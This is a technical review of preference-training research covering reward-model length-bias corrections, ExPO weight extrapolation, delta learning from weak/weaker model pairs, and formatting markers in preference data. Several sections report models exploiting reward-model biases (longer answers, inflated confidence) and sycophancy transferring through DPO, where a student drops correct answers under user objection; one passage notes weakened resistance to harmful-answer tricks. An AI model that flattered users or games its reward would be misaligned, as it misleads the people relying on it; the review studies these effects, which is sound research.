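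*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects several features at once, chosen separately for each dataset. Across five reward models, this raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points when correcting one feature per dataset. One of the tests consists of pairs in which style and human preference conflict, so a reward model that simply disliked the style would also do well on it. More convincingly, language models trained with an edited reward were less wordy and less sycophantic, and a separate model judged their answers to be about as good.

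### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one feature from the reward can shift training pressure to another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model using a leading reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No length penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
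|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But the model also became more confident, its confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct, and it answered far fewer general knowledge questions correctly on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

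An example with invented numbers shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose length and confidence follow bell curves among the starting model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Hedges take up words, so the more confident answers are shorter, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model adds a certain number of points for each unit of length and of confidence. At the optimum, the averages then shift in proportion to:

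push on length = length weight − 0.5 × confidence weight

push on confidence = confidence weight − 0.5 × length weight

| | Length weight | Confidence weight | Push on length | Push on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length bias removed | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Removing the length bias doubles the push towards confidence, even though the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed. The reward for length had been reducing that push, because longer answers contain more hedges. If length and confidence were unrelated in the starting model, the push towards confidence would be 1 both before and after the correction.

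Inspecting the reward model therefore can't reveal the problem, because the outcome also depends on the language model trained with it. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. They construct four starting models for which every measurement of the reward model on a fixed test set is identical. After the same correction, training improves the first cleanly, improves the second with a side effect, moves the bias to another feature in the third and makes the fourth worse without moving the bias. Even the true quality of every answer in the test set wouldn't distinguish these cases. Comparing answers from models trained with and without the correction does distinguish them, if the comparison covers quality and every other feature that might have moved.

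In a retest on five reward models, a published length correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But training and answer selection compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. When one corrected model chose among several answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

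Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. That standard is demanding, and a correction may have worked even if the report on it falls short. Liu and colleagues later came closer to meeting that standard by measuring quality, wordiness and sycophancy in trained models, but their main comparison leaves out stated confidence, the feature that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Any list of features may also be incomplete. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also favour or penalise answers whose wording is typical of particular language models, a feature few people would have thought to check.

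### When length carries content

Longer answers sometimes deserve a higher reward because they can contain more information or more steps of reasoning. *CoLD* (2025), which corrects length bias in reward models that score the steps of mathematical solutions, tested a length penalty without the rest of its method. Solutions got shorter but no more accurate, and in some cases accuracy fell. The paper attributes this to the penalty removing useful steps along with redundant ones.

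Some recent reward models penalize long answers too heavily. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to 477 words without changing the result. The expansion made several leading reward models less likely to score the correct solution above an incorrect one of normal length. The developers of these models had selected their training data to remove the preference for long answers.

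A milder correction doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction and used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two ways a correction can go too far. Weakening the correction solves the problem if it is merely too strong, but generally not if the feature it removes was partly a sign of quality.

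Lost content may also explain part of the fall in TriviaQA accuracy under the length penalty. A model forced to be brief has less room to recall related facts before answering, while a multiple-choice test such as MMLU requires only a letter. Stated confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that fall came from overconfidence and how much from the missing words.

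## Extrapolating model weights makes answers longer

A method called ExPO, short for model extrapolation, takes the change that preference training makes to a model's weights and continues it after training has stopped. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, start with two saved copies of a model, one from before preference training (with weights θ₀) and one from after it (θ₁). They then calculate a third set of weights:

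θ₂ = θ₁ + α (θ₁ − θ₀)

This is the earlier weight formula, with the model before preference training as the novice, the model after it as the expert, and α = w − 1. At α = 0.5, the new model's weights are 1.5 times as far from the novice's as the expert's are. The calculation requires no further training, and the new model takes no more compute to run than the expert.

### Why going further can help

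Let Ω(θ) be a score for how well a model with weights θ satisfies people's preferences, and write Δθ for θ₁ − θ₀. For a small step, the first-order approximation is:

Ω(θ₁ + α Δθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

The gradient ∇Ω(θ₁) is the direction in which the score rises fastest from θ₁. Extrapolation helps if Δθ points at least partly in that direction, which means the score is still rising at θ₁ along the line from θ₀. Zheng and colleagues assume that it usually is, because training tends to stop early. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and preference labels are a noisy guide to what people want. But a higher score at θ₁ than at θ₀ doesn't guarantee that the score is still rising, since it could have peaked between the two.

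The same approximation applies to any smooth property of the model, including the average length of its answers. If length is increasing along the line at θ₁, a further step will increase it again, whether or not quality can still improve. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ExPO can amplify such spurious features.

### Results on twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, using α between 0.1 and 0.5. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. Raw and length-controlled win rates rose for all twelve models, but the length-controlled rates always rose less.

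| Model | Change in raw win rate (points) | Change in length-controlled win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| internlm2-20b | +10.1 | +2.4 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | +7.6 | +4.5 |
| internlm2-7b | +7.6 | +4.4 |
| zephyr-7b-alpha | +3.8 | +3.6 |
| starling-7b-beta | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| Average of all twelve | +4.4 | +2.1 |

For internlm2-20b, about three-quarters of the gain disappears after correcting for length. This suggests that its answers got longer and the judge rewarded the length, but the extra words weren't necessarily padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) found that length influences language-model judges through the amount of information in an answer, so the correction may also remove credit for useful content. The remaining 2.4 points don't measure correctness either, because the correction doesn't adjust for other features, such as formatting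 and a confident tone.

Tests with answer keys measure correctness more directly. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by less than a point for every model. On the GSM8K word problems, six models improved and six got worse. Two of the improvements were large (from 14.0% to 28.3% and from 11.4% to 27.3%), and without those two models the average change was −0.8 points. The largest fall, from 67.3% to 59.6%, was in llama3-8b-iter, even though its length-controlled win rate rose from 36.0% to 37.8%. A judge can therefore prefer the extrapolated model even when it makes more arithmetic mistakes.

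The most encouraging result is on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. All twelve models improved, with an average gain of 2.0 points and a smallest gain of 0.1. Moving the weights in this direction may therefore make models somewhat more truthful, but a general shift towards cautious answers could also raise the score.

### How the amount of training affects the direction

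To see what makes a good direction for extrapolation, Zheng and colleagues trained the same starting model with DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4. Chosen answers average 319 tokens, 15% more than the 277 tokens of rejected ones. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates before and after extrapolation.

| Share of data | Best α | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
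|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 5.0% → 11.5% | 9.1% → 14.7% |
| 10% | 8 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

The model trained on 20% of the data extrapolated best. After extrapolation, it outperformed the model trained on all the data, even when that model was extrapolated too. The published version of the paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), describes this as a model with 20% of the training steps outperforming the fully trained one.

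The large values of α are less extreme than they look. If weights moved in a constant direction at a constant rate, extrapolating with α = 25 after training on 5% of the data would put the model at 26 × 5% = 130% of the distance covered by full training. The best α for the other four models would put them at 90%, 70%, 60% and 130%. Real training is less regular, but the arithmetic suggests that ExPO mostly replaces training the model didn't get.

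Answer length behaved differently in the model trained on 40% of the data, where even a very small α made answers much longer without a lasting increase in reward. Across the models, the highest rewards typically came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than the chosen answers in the training data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same mismatch in preference training generally, where answers lengthen by much more than the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers.

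Zheng and colleagues suggest that 5% or 10% of the data is too little to estimate the direction accurately. They speculate that the model trained on 40% had learned length as a shortcut, which then became part of the weight difference.

Another experiment partly supports this. Zheng and colleagues used the same 20% of the data but trained models with a higher learning rate or for more passes through it. These models had higher rewards before extrapolation but lower peak rewards after it, and their answers became long at a small α. If the extra training had only moved the models further along the same line, the peak would have been just as high, but at a smaller α. The lower peak means that the direction itself had become worse. The experiment doesn't show that length was the reason. Training on pairs of equal length would have tested this more directly, but Zheng and colleagues didn't do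 so.

The model trained on all the data doesn't fit the explanation well. If more data meant a stronger length shortcut, this model should have extrapolated worst, but it gained 2.8 length-controlled points, while the model trained on 40% gained 2.0. Only one model was trained on each share of the data, so chance may account for some of the pattern.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) offers a possible mechanism for the shortcut. In a sample of 1,000 preference pairs, DPO's training loss was larger when the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one. Training therefore concentrated on those pairs, making long chosen answers more likely and short rejected ones less likely.

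Preference training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which tests whether models can recall articles they have studied, ordinary DPO produced answers of only 15 words. Some of the rejected answers were long and correct, so training against them also discouraged the model from giving reasons. A modified method produced answers of about 200 words, and on the questions that only this method got right, the recalled material usually contained the answer. With too much training, answers grew longer without adding useful content, because the model gave its answer near the start and then repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit.

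### Choosing α with a reward model

Zheng and colleagues chose α by generating answers at several values and keeping the value whose answers had the highest average score from an outside reward model. None of the twelve released models was trained with this reward model, so they hadn't learned to exploit its weaknesses. But reward models learn from similar data and can share a preference for length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), subtracting the reward expected from an answer's length alone raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard test by an average of 3.1 points. More recently, Fein and colleagues measured correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between length and reward in two open reward models.

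Zheng and colleagues don't report how strongly their own reward model favoured longer answers. The preference must have had a limit, because rewards peaked at moderate lengths, but even a mild preference could have led them to choose a larger α than the quality of the answers justified. In the UltraFeedback experiments, GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so its judgments aren't a fully independent check either.

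### Which pairs of models fail

ExPO worked when the expert was made by giving the novice further preference training. Zheng and colleagues also tried four other kinds of model pair, with α from 0.1 to 0.5, and none of them benefited.

| Novice | Expert | Effect of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same model after learning to follow instructions | Reward fell |
| Instruction-following model | Newer model built on a different base | Model collapsed |
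| Instruction-following model | Newer model built on the same base | No benefit |
| Preference-trained model | Newer model built on the same base | No benefit |

For the last two pairs, they suggest that the score peaks somewhere between the novice and the expert and is already falling by the expert. The expert can then score higher than the novice even though extrapolating past the expert lowers the score.

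Some straight lines through weight space are unreliable even between the two models they connect. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) blended the weights of Qwen2.5 with those of its programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder. At all three model sizes, the blends performed worse than both originals. The paper found no such dip when it blended a small model with versions of itself that had received different amounts of training on mathematics. Extensive retraining may therefore move a model too far from its starting point for the line between them to be reliable.

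Extrapolating from a model's weights before and after training can also fail. *DisTaC* (2025) scaled up the weight changes from training image classifiers on eight tasks. Accuracy fell quickly beyond w = 1, and at w = 3 it was lower on every task than before training. The trained classifiers were probably already near the best point along their line, whereas ExPO depends on training stopping short of that point.

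These failures matter for human labels. A natural design would train one model on novices' answers and another on experts' answers, both from the same starting point, then extrapolate from the first through the second. The expert model would not continue the novice model's training. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tried something similar with two models, one tuned for realistic scenarios and the other for adversarial ones. Extrapolating directly between them soon became unstable, while adding multiples of each learned preference direction was much more stable.

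Such a design can work if the two models differ in only one controlled way. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two programming models from the same starting point. The novice was rewarded for passing small tests, which slow programs can also pass, while the expert had to pass every test. Increasing w led to fewer programs that were too slow but more that were wrong. This trade-off continued smoothly to w = 1.5, while the share of hard problems solved barely changed. At w = 2, the extrapolated model's correct programs ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the expert's on the 141 problems that both solved. Extrapolation amplified efficiency, the one difference built into the pair, without making the model solve more problems.

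At extreme values of w in either direction, many outputs reached the length limit without a usable answer. This looks more like a general breakdown than a learned preference for length, which would have lengthened outputs in one direction and shortened them in the other. But in ExPO, answers got longer at a very small α, so a breakdown is a less likely cause there.

### Training on answers that a program can check

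Later work on weight extrapolation has moved from preferences to problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward when a program confirms that its final answer is right, so a judge's preference for length doesn't affect the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that most weights move in nearly straight lines during this training. They used the first 300 steps to predict later weights. Accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked at the weights predicted for about step 900, or w = 3, and fell with further extrapolation.

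They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which extrapolation multiplies along with the useful part. To limit these errors, they return to real training at regular intervals. By alternating 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones, they matched 1,100 steps of ordinary training using 180 real steps.

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduce these errors by fitting a trend to every saved version of the model instead of only two. They keep a single direction of change for each weight matrix and discard the rest as noise. Extrapolating from the first 15% of training, they got a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 71.6% on the MATH test, compared with 67.7% for ExPO and 71.5% for full training. The next table shows the results of extrapolating to step 1,000, twice the length of full training.

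| Model | Full training (500 steps) | Extrapolated from first 50 steps | Extrapolated from first 125 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 71.5% | 66.3% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 85.5% | 78.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 88.5% | 22.7% | 85.6% |

Observing more training made the direction much better for the largest model and much worse for the 4-billion-parameter model. A direction can therefore get worse with more training even when the reward checks only correctness, so the length shortcut may not fully explain ExPO's poor result with 40% of the data.

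The best extrapolated models in these tests scored 71.7%, 85.6% and 88.0% on MATH, almost the same as full training. As with ExPO, extrapolation mainly saved training time. Wang and colleagues did beat their trained model by extrapolating its output scores instead of its weights, a method close to the original probability formula. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests and one programming test rose from 44.8% to 46.7%.

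## Training on a weak model's answers over a weaker model's

Weight extrapolation continues a change that a model has already undergone. Preference training can also apply the gap between two models to a third. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained language models on preference pairs in which a weak model wrote every chosen answer and an even weaker one wrote every rejected answer. The model being trained, the student, sometimes started out better than both and still improved.

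In this set-up, the weak model is the expert and the weaker one is the novice, even if the expert is worse than the student. With the student instead of the expert as the reference, the theoretical optimum of DPO becomes:

log p_trained = log p_student + (1/β)(log p_expert − log p_novice) + constant

The expert's log-probability appears only inside the gap, so its low level need not hold the student back. Geng and colleagues set β to 5 or 10 but divided it by the length of the answer in tokens. For a 700-token answer, a β of 5 is effectively about 0.007, and the optimum adds 140 times the gap. A single pass through the data doesn't reach that optimum.

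The delta learning hypothesis is that, for some natural preference pairs, preference training lifts the student above the quality of the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than what the student can already write and imitating it doesn't help. "Delta" means the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The hypothesis doesn't specify which gaps work or what other differences come with them.

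### Three bold sections over two

Geng and colleagues first studied a feature unrelated to correctness, the number of bold-headed sections in an answer. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, write answers with a specified number of these sections, and checked the count with a program. They then trained the same model on about 16,000 examples and counted the sections in its answers to new prompts.

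| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

The untrained model already wrote more bold sections than either kind of training answer, so training it to imitate the answers with three bold sections lowered its count. Training it to prefer those answers to ones with two raised the count to 81.1. On a straight line from the novice's 2 through the expert's 3, 81.1 corresponds to w = 79. In one answer the count rose from 5 to 89, and in long stretches every word is bold, including "the" and "to".

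Geng and colleagues had defined more sections as better, so the experiment succeeded by their measure. For anyone who wants a useful answer, the added sections are an artifact, extrapolated far beyond the number in either source's answers. The control runs confirm that the difference between the paired answers sets the direction of the change, since the section count fell when they reversed the pairs and hardly changed when both answers had the same number of sections.

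The formula can't explain a count like 81 bold sections. Neither source wrote answers with 80 bold sections, so both give such answers a probability of practically zero, and the gap between two such answers' log-probabilities is undefined. The student learned from the pairs only that three bold sections are better than two, and it generalised from there. Extrapolating far past human experts would have the same problem, because the labels would contain no answers that far past them.

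### The same procedure applied to ability

The main experiment adapted the published training recipe of Tülu 3, an open language model. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from many strong models and used GPT-4o to pick the better ones. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without judging the answers. They used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 before preference training.

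| Test | Novice | Expert | Student before | Student after | Student after Tülu 3's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.4 | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.5 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
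| HumanEval (programming) | 83.0 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged answers) | 7.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Average of all eleven tests | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The student's average rose by 6.2 points, 0.4 more than with Tülu 3's far more expensive data. That difference means little, because Geng and colleagues reported the best of five runs with different random seeds, as Tülu 3's developers had done. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, the student's average still rose by about 4.4 points and was 66.1 with both datasets.

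On MATH, the expert started far ahead of the student and stayed ahead, so the student may have been catching up rather than extrapolating past the expert. Training on Llama 3.2 3B's answers over 1B's gives a better example. On GSM8K, whose problems have an answer key, this expert scored 75.7%, about the same as the student's 76.0%. Preference training raised the student's score to 81.5%, more than five points above both starting scores, while imitating the expert's answers lowered it to 70.3%, according to Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*.

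Longer answers are an unlikely explanation. In the Qwen data, the larger model's chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, perhaps because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, its labels matched the rule "larger model wins" 80.5% of the time. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9 and wrote answers about 200 characters longer, so GPT-4o may have added a length bias that the rule lacked.

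Other differences between the answers are harder to separate from quality. Geng and colleagues found some pairs where only the expert was right, some where it gave more detail, and some where it explained its reasoning while the novice gave only an answer. In one pair, the question is when humans first settled the world. The expert's answer is longer and organised by continent, but it wrongly places the first settlement of Europe in the Levant. Training on that pair rewards the mistake along with the detail and layout.

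Larger projects have since used the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, says that at one point imitating answers from the much larger Qwen3 32B made the model worse. Pairing the same answers with deliberately poor ones made them useful again. Looking back on that work, Geng and Lambert describe a model that scored better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they attribute to length bias.

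### Which gaps help and which hurt

Geng and colleagues also trained the student on each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the difference between the paired models' grades rose to about 0.55, then levelled off.

Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model's made it worse than no training at all. During training on these pairs, the student became less likely to produce the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the student's own, pushing it away from the rejected one teaches it to avoid good behaviour. The optimum in the formula contains no such effect, so the effect would come from how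 training approaches that optimum. Another possibility is that two strong models differ little in correctness, so style makes up a larger share of the difference between them.

The 2025 paper *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues instead that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that a student shouldn't be expected to become much better than those answers. The Qwen experiments support part of this. When the expert was the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was well below the student's level, the student gained only 2.1 points. But once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little, and training the student to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers worked better than training it to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's. In the GSM8K result, too, the student clearly outperformed the source of its chosen answers.

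*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the gain depends on the chosen answers being right. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers to 3,500 mathematics problems, and the researchers paired them in every combination of right and wrong. The student scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones worked best, but even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones improved its score.

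Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But the student also improved in the two of four combinations where both answers were right or both were wrong. Those answers came from the same model, so it isn't obvious what made the chosen one better. Some of the gain may come from this kind of training in general, regardless of how the two answers differ. That can't fully explain the gain on Geng and colleagues' data, since reversing the pairs in a similar experiment lowered the student's average from 63.9 to 63.2, while the correct order raised it to 64.3.

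### A proof for a simple classifier

To understand why a gap between two weak sources can help a stronger student, Geng and colleagues analysed logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Each model is an arrow in a space of d dimensions, and it answers "yes" to every input on its own side of the space. One arrow, the truth, gives all the correct answers. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the truth:

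accuracy = 1 − angle/π

The cosine of that angle, α, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. On each input, training makes the student more likely to give the expert's answer and less likely to give the novice's. These changes cancel where the two agree. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves along the difference between the expert's arrow and the novice's, each scaled to length 1. This is weight extrapolation again, starting from a third model.

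Every arrow has a part that points along the truth and a part at right angles to it, which holds its errors. The gap's truth part is α_expert − α_novice. It is positive whenever the expert is better than the novice, however bad both are. The gap's other part can still spoil the result by enlarging errors the student already has. The theorem weighs the two against each other:

κ = (α_expert − α_novice)(1 − α_student²) − α_student × overlap

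The overlap is the dot product of the student's off-truth part and the gap's off-truth part, after the student's vector is scaled to length 1. It is large when the two parts point the same way. The condition for success is κ > 0. When it holds, the student becomes more accurate with high probability, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings.

The expression for κ comes from how the student's cosine changes over a very small step along the gap. The cosine is the student's truth part divided by its total length. For each unit moved, the step adds α_expert − α_novice to the truth part and α_student(α_expert − α_novice) + overlap to the total length. κ is the first amount minus α_student times the second.

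An expert with a cosine of 0.6, a novice with 0.5 and a student with 0.8 have accuracies of 70.5%, 66.7% and 79.5%, so the student is well ahead of both. The useful term is (0.6 − 0.5)(1 − 0.8²) = 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. Training helps as long as 0.8 × overlap is less than 0.036, which means an overlap below 0.045.

The student's off-truth part has length 0.6. If the expert's errors are unrelated to the novice's, the gap's off-truth part has length about 1.18. For their overlap to be below 0.045, the two parts must then be almost perpendicular, with a cosine under 0.064.

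In many dimensions, though, two randomly chosen arrows are almost always nearly perpendicular, because their cosine is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. If errors point in random directions, the condition fails for about 26% of pairs in 100 dimensions, about 2% in 1,000 and practically none in 10,000. Geng and colleagues prove a general version of this. For an 80% accurate student and sources that are 70% and 60% accurate, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs to help, and language models have billions of weights.

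The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it may be very small. In the worked example with unrelated errors, the best point on the line has an accuracy of 79.55%, up from 79.52%. The gap's off-truth part is almost twelve times as long as its truth part, so the sources' errors soon outweigh the benefit.

If the expert and novice instead make the same errors, with their off-truth parts pointing in the same direction, most of those errors cancel in the subtraction. When the shared errors are unrelated to the student's own, the best point reaches 85.4%, after a push of about ten times the gap. Karras and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators, where guidance undid damage only when both models had the same kind of damage. The large gains on GSM8K would make more sense if two models from one family share most of their mistakes, but nobody has measured this for the Qwen or Llama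 pairs.

### When errors come with skill

The step from "κ must be positive" to "most pairs will do" relies on the assumption that the sources' errors point in random directions, with no particular relation to the student's. That assumption may not hold when artifacts are linked to expertise. This is an inference from the condition, and Geng and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it.

Random errors overlap very little in high dimensions because nothing aligns them. But an artifact of expertise is part of the gap between experts and novices because experts have more of it, and the student may well have picked it up too, from expert text or earlier preference training. Adding dimensions doesn't reduce this overlap.

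Suppose the gap in the worked example has a component of 0.3 along an artifact direction, and the student has a component of 0.2 along the same direction. Even if everything else is perpendicular, the overlap is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is above the limit of 0.045. Then κ = 0.036 − 0.8 × 0.06 = −0.012, so training makes the student less accurate from the first step. This would happen even in a million dimensions and even if the expert were better than the novice. The artifact makes up only 11% of the student's errors in squared length, so it doesn't have to dominate them to cause this.

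If the student starts with too little of the feature, at −0.2, the same gap helps, because κ rises to 0.084. Adding detail to answers that are too terse might help in this way, much as extra colour at first made pale images more realistic. But pushing far enough takes the student past the right amount, and the artifact then makes its answers worse.

In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, training a student to prefer a weak model's answers over a weaker model's may have made it easier to trick into harmful answers. The weak model, Qwen 2.5 3B, scored 57.6 for resisting such tricks, while its smaller sibling scored 71.1. After training on that pair, the student's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that it fell because the preferred answers came from the model that was worse on this trait. That explains only part of the fall, since training on Tülu 3's own data, with the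 same prompts, lowered the score to 79.1.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions that every model first answered correctly. Larger models often give in more. The student was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before preference training, and the preference pairs came from Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

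| Model | Drops a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Novice (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.6% |
| Expert (32 billion parameters) | 13.6% |
| Student before training | 12.5% |
| Student, expert's answers preferred | 38.1% |
| Student, novice's answers preferred | 0.6% |

The student gave in almost three times as often as the expert. Its MMLU accuracy rose slightly in the same run, from 56.3% to 57.7%, so the training would have looked like a modest success on a test of knowledge alone. Imitation did less damage than DPO. On Olmo 3's full preference data, about half of which comes from this pair, imitating the chosen answers raised the rate of giving in to 21.3%, while DPO raised it to 31.6%.

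The direction of the change depended on the trait, not on model size itself. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the expert's rate to the novice's explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. In the OLMo 2 family, the larger model gives in less often than the smaller one, and training the student to prefer the larger model's answers left the student's rate almost unchanged, at 11.9%.

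Reading the answers would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples in the full data were conversations with more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found none in which the model gave in to a mistaken objection. The chosen answers endorsed the user's position slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the behaviour. The gap between two sources can therefore include an artifact that isn't visible in their answers. Style can also reveal which source wrote an answer, and Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, blame such stylistic markers for their poor results with single pairs of models.

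Combining several pairs might reduce the random part of the error. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter student on pairs from three model families and merged the resulting weight changes. The merged model gained 6.8 points on reasoning tests, compared with 4.7 for the best single pair. Merging should weaken errors specific to one family, but not a tendency that the larger models in all three families share.

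## Style markers when one large model is always preferred to one small model

Language models format their answers differently, so one may put headers over its paragraphs while another boxes its final answer. If one large model writes every chosen answer in a preference dataset and one small model writes every rejected answer, any difference between their formatting habits appears throughout the dataset. A student trained on it can learn the larger model's habits instead of its skill. Curci and colleagues worked out how strongly such habits predict which answer was chosen, then looked for the effect in data from several pairs of models.

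### How well one marker predicts the label

Suppose someone has to guess which answer in each pair is the chosen one, and can see only whether each answer has headers. If just one answer has them, the guesser picks that one. If both or neither do, the guesser tosses a coin. Let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has headers, and b the share in which only the rejected answer does. The guesser is right on all of a, on none of b and on half of the rest:

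accuracy = a + ½ (1 − a − b) = ½ + ½ (a − b)

Pairs in which both answers have headers add equally to the two models' header rates, so a − b is simply the difference between those rates. This gives the formula:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_chosen − p_rejected|

p_chosen and p_rejected are the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have the marker. The absolute value accounts for markers that are more common in rejected answers, for which the guesser should pick the answer without the marker.

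If the large model uses headers in 70% of its answers and the small one independently uses them in 20%, the chosen answer alone has headers in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs, and the rejected answer alone has them in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. The guesser picks the answer with headers and guesses at random in the remaining 38% of pairs, so it is right 56% + 19% = 75% of the time.

The formula also applies to correctness, since an answer is either correct or not. If the large model is right 80% of the time and the small one 60%, correctness predicts the label only 60% of the time, and headers are the better clue. Real gaps in correctness can be smaller than these 20 points. Sun and colleagues checked the final answers of seven pairs of models against answer keys. On school mathematics problems, the larger model was right more often by only 6.3 to 7.7 percentage points, so correctness predicts the label 53%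 to 54% of the time. On questions that require several web searches, the gap was 13.8 to 16.3 points, so correctness predicts the label 57% to 58% of the time.

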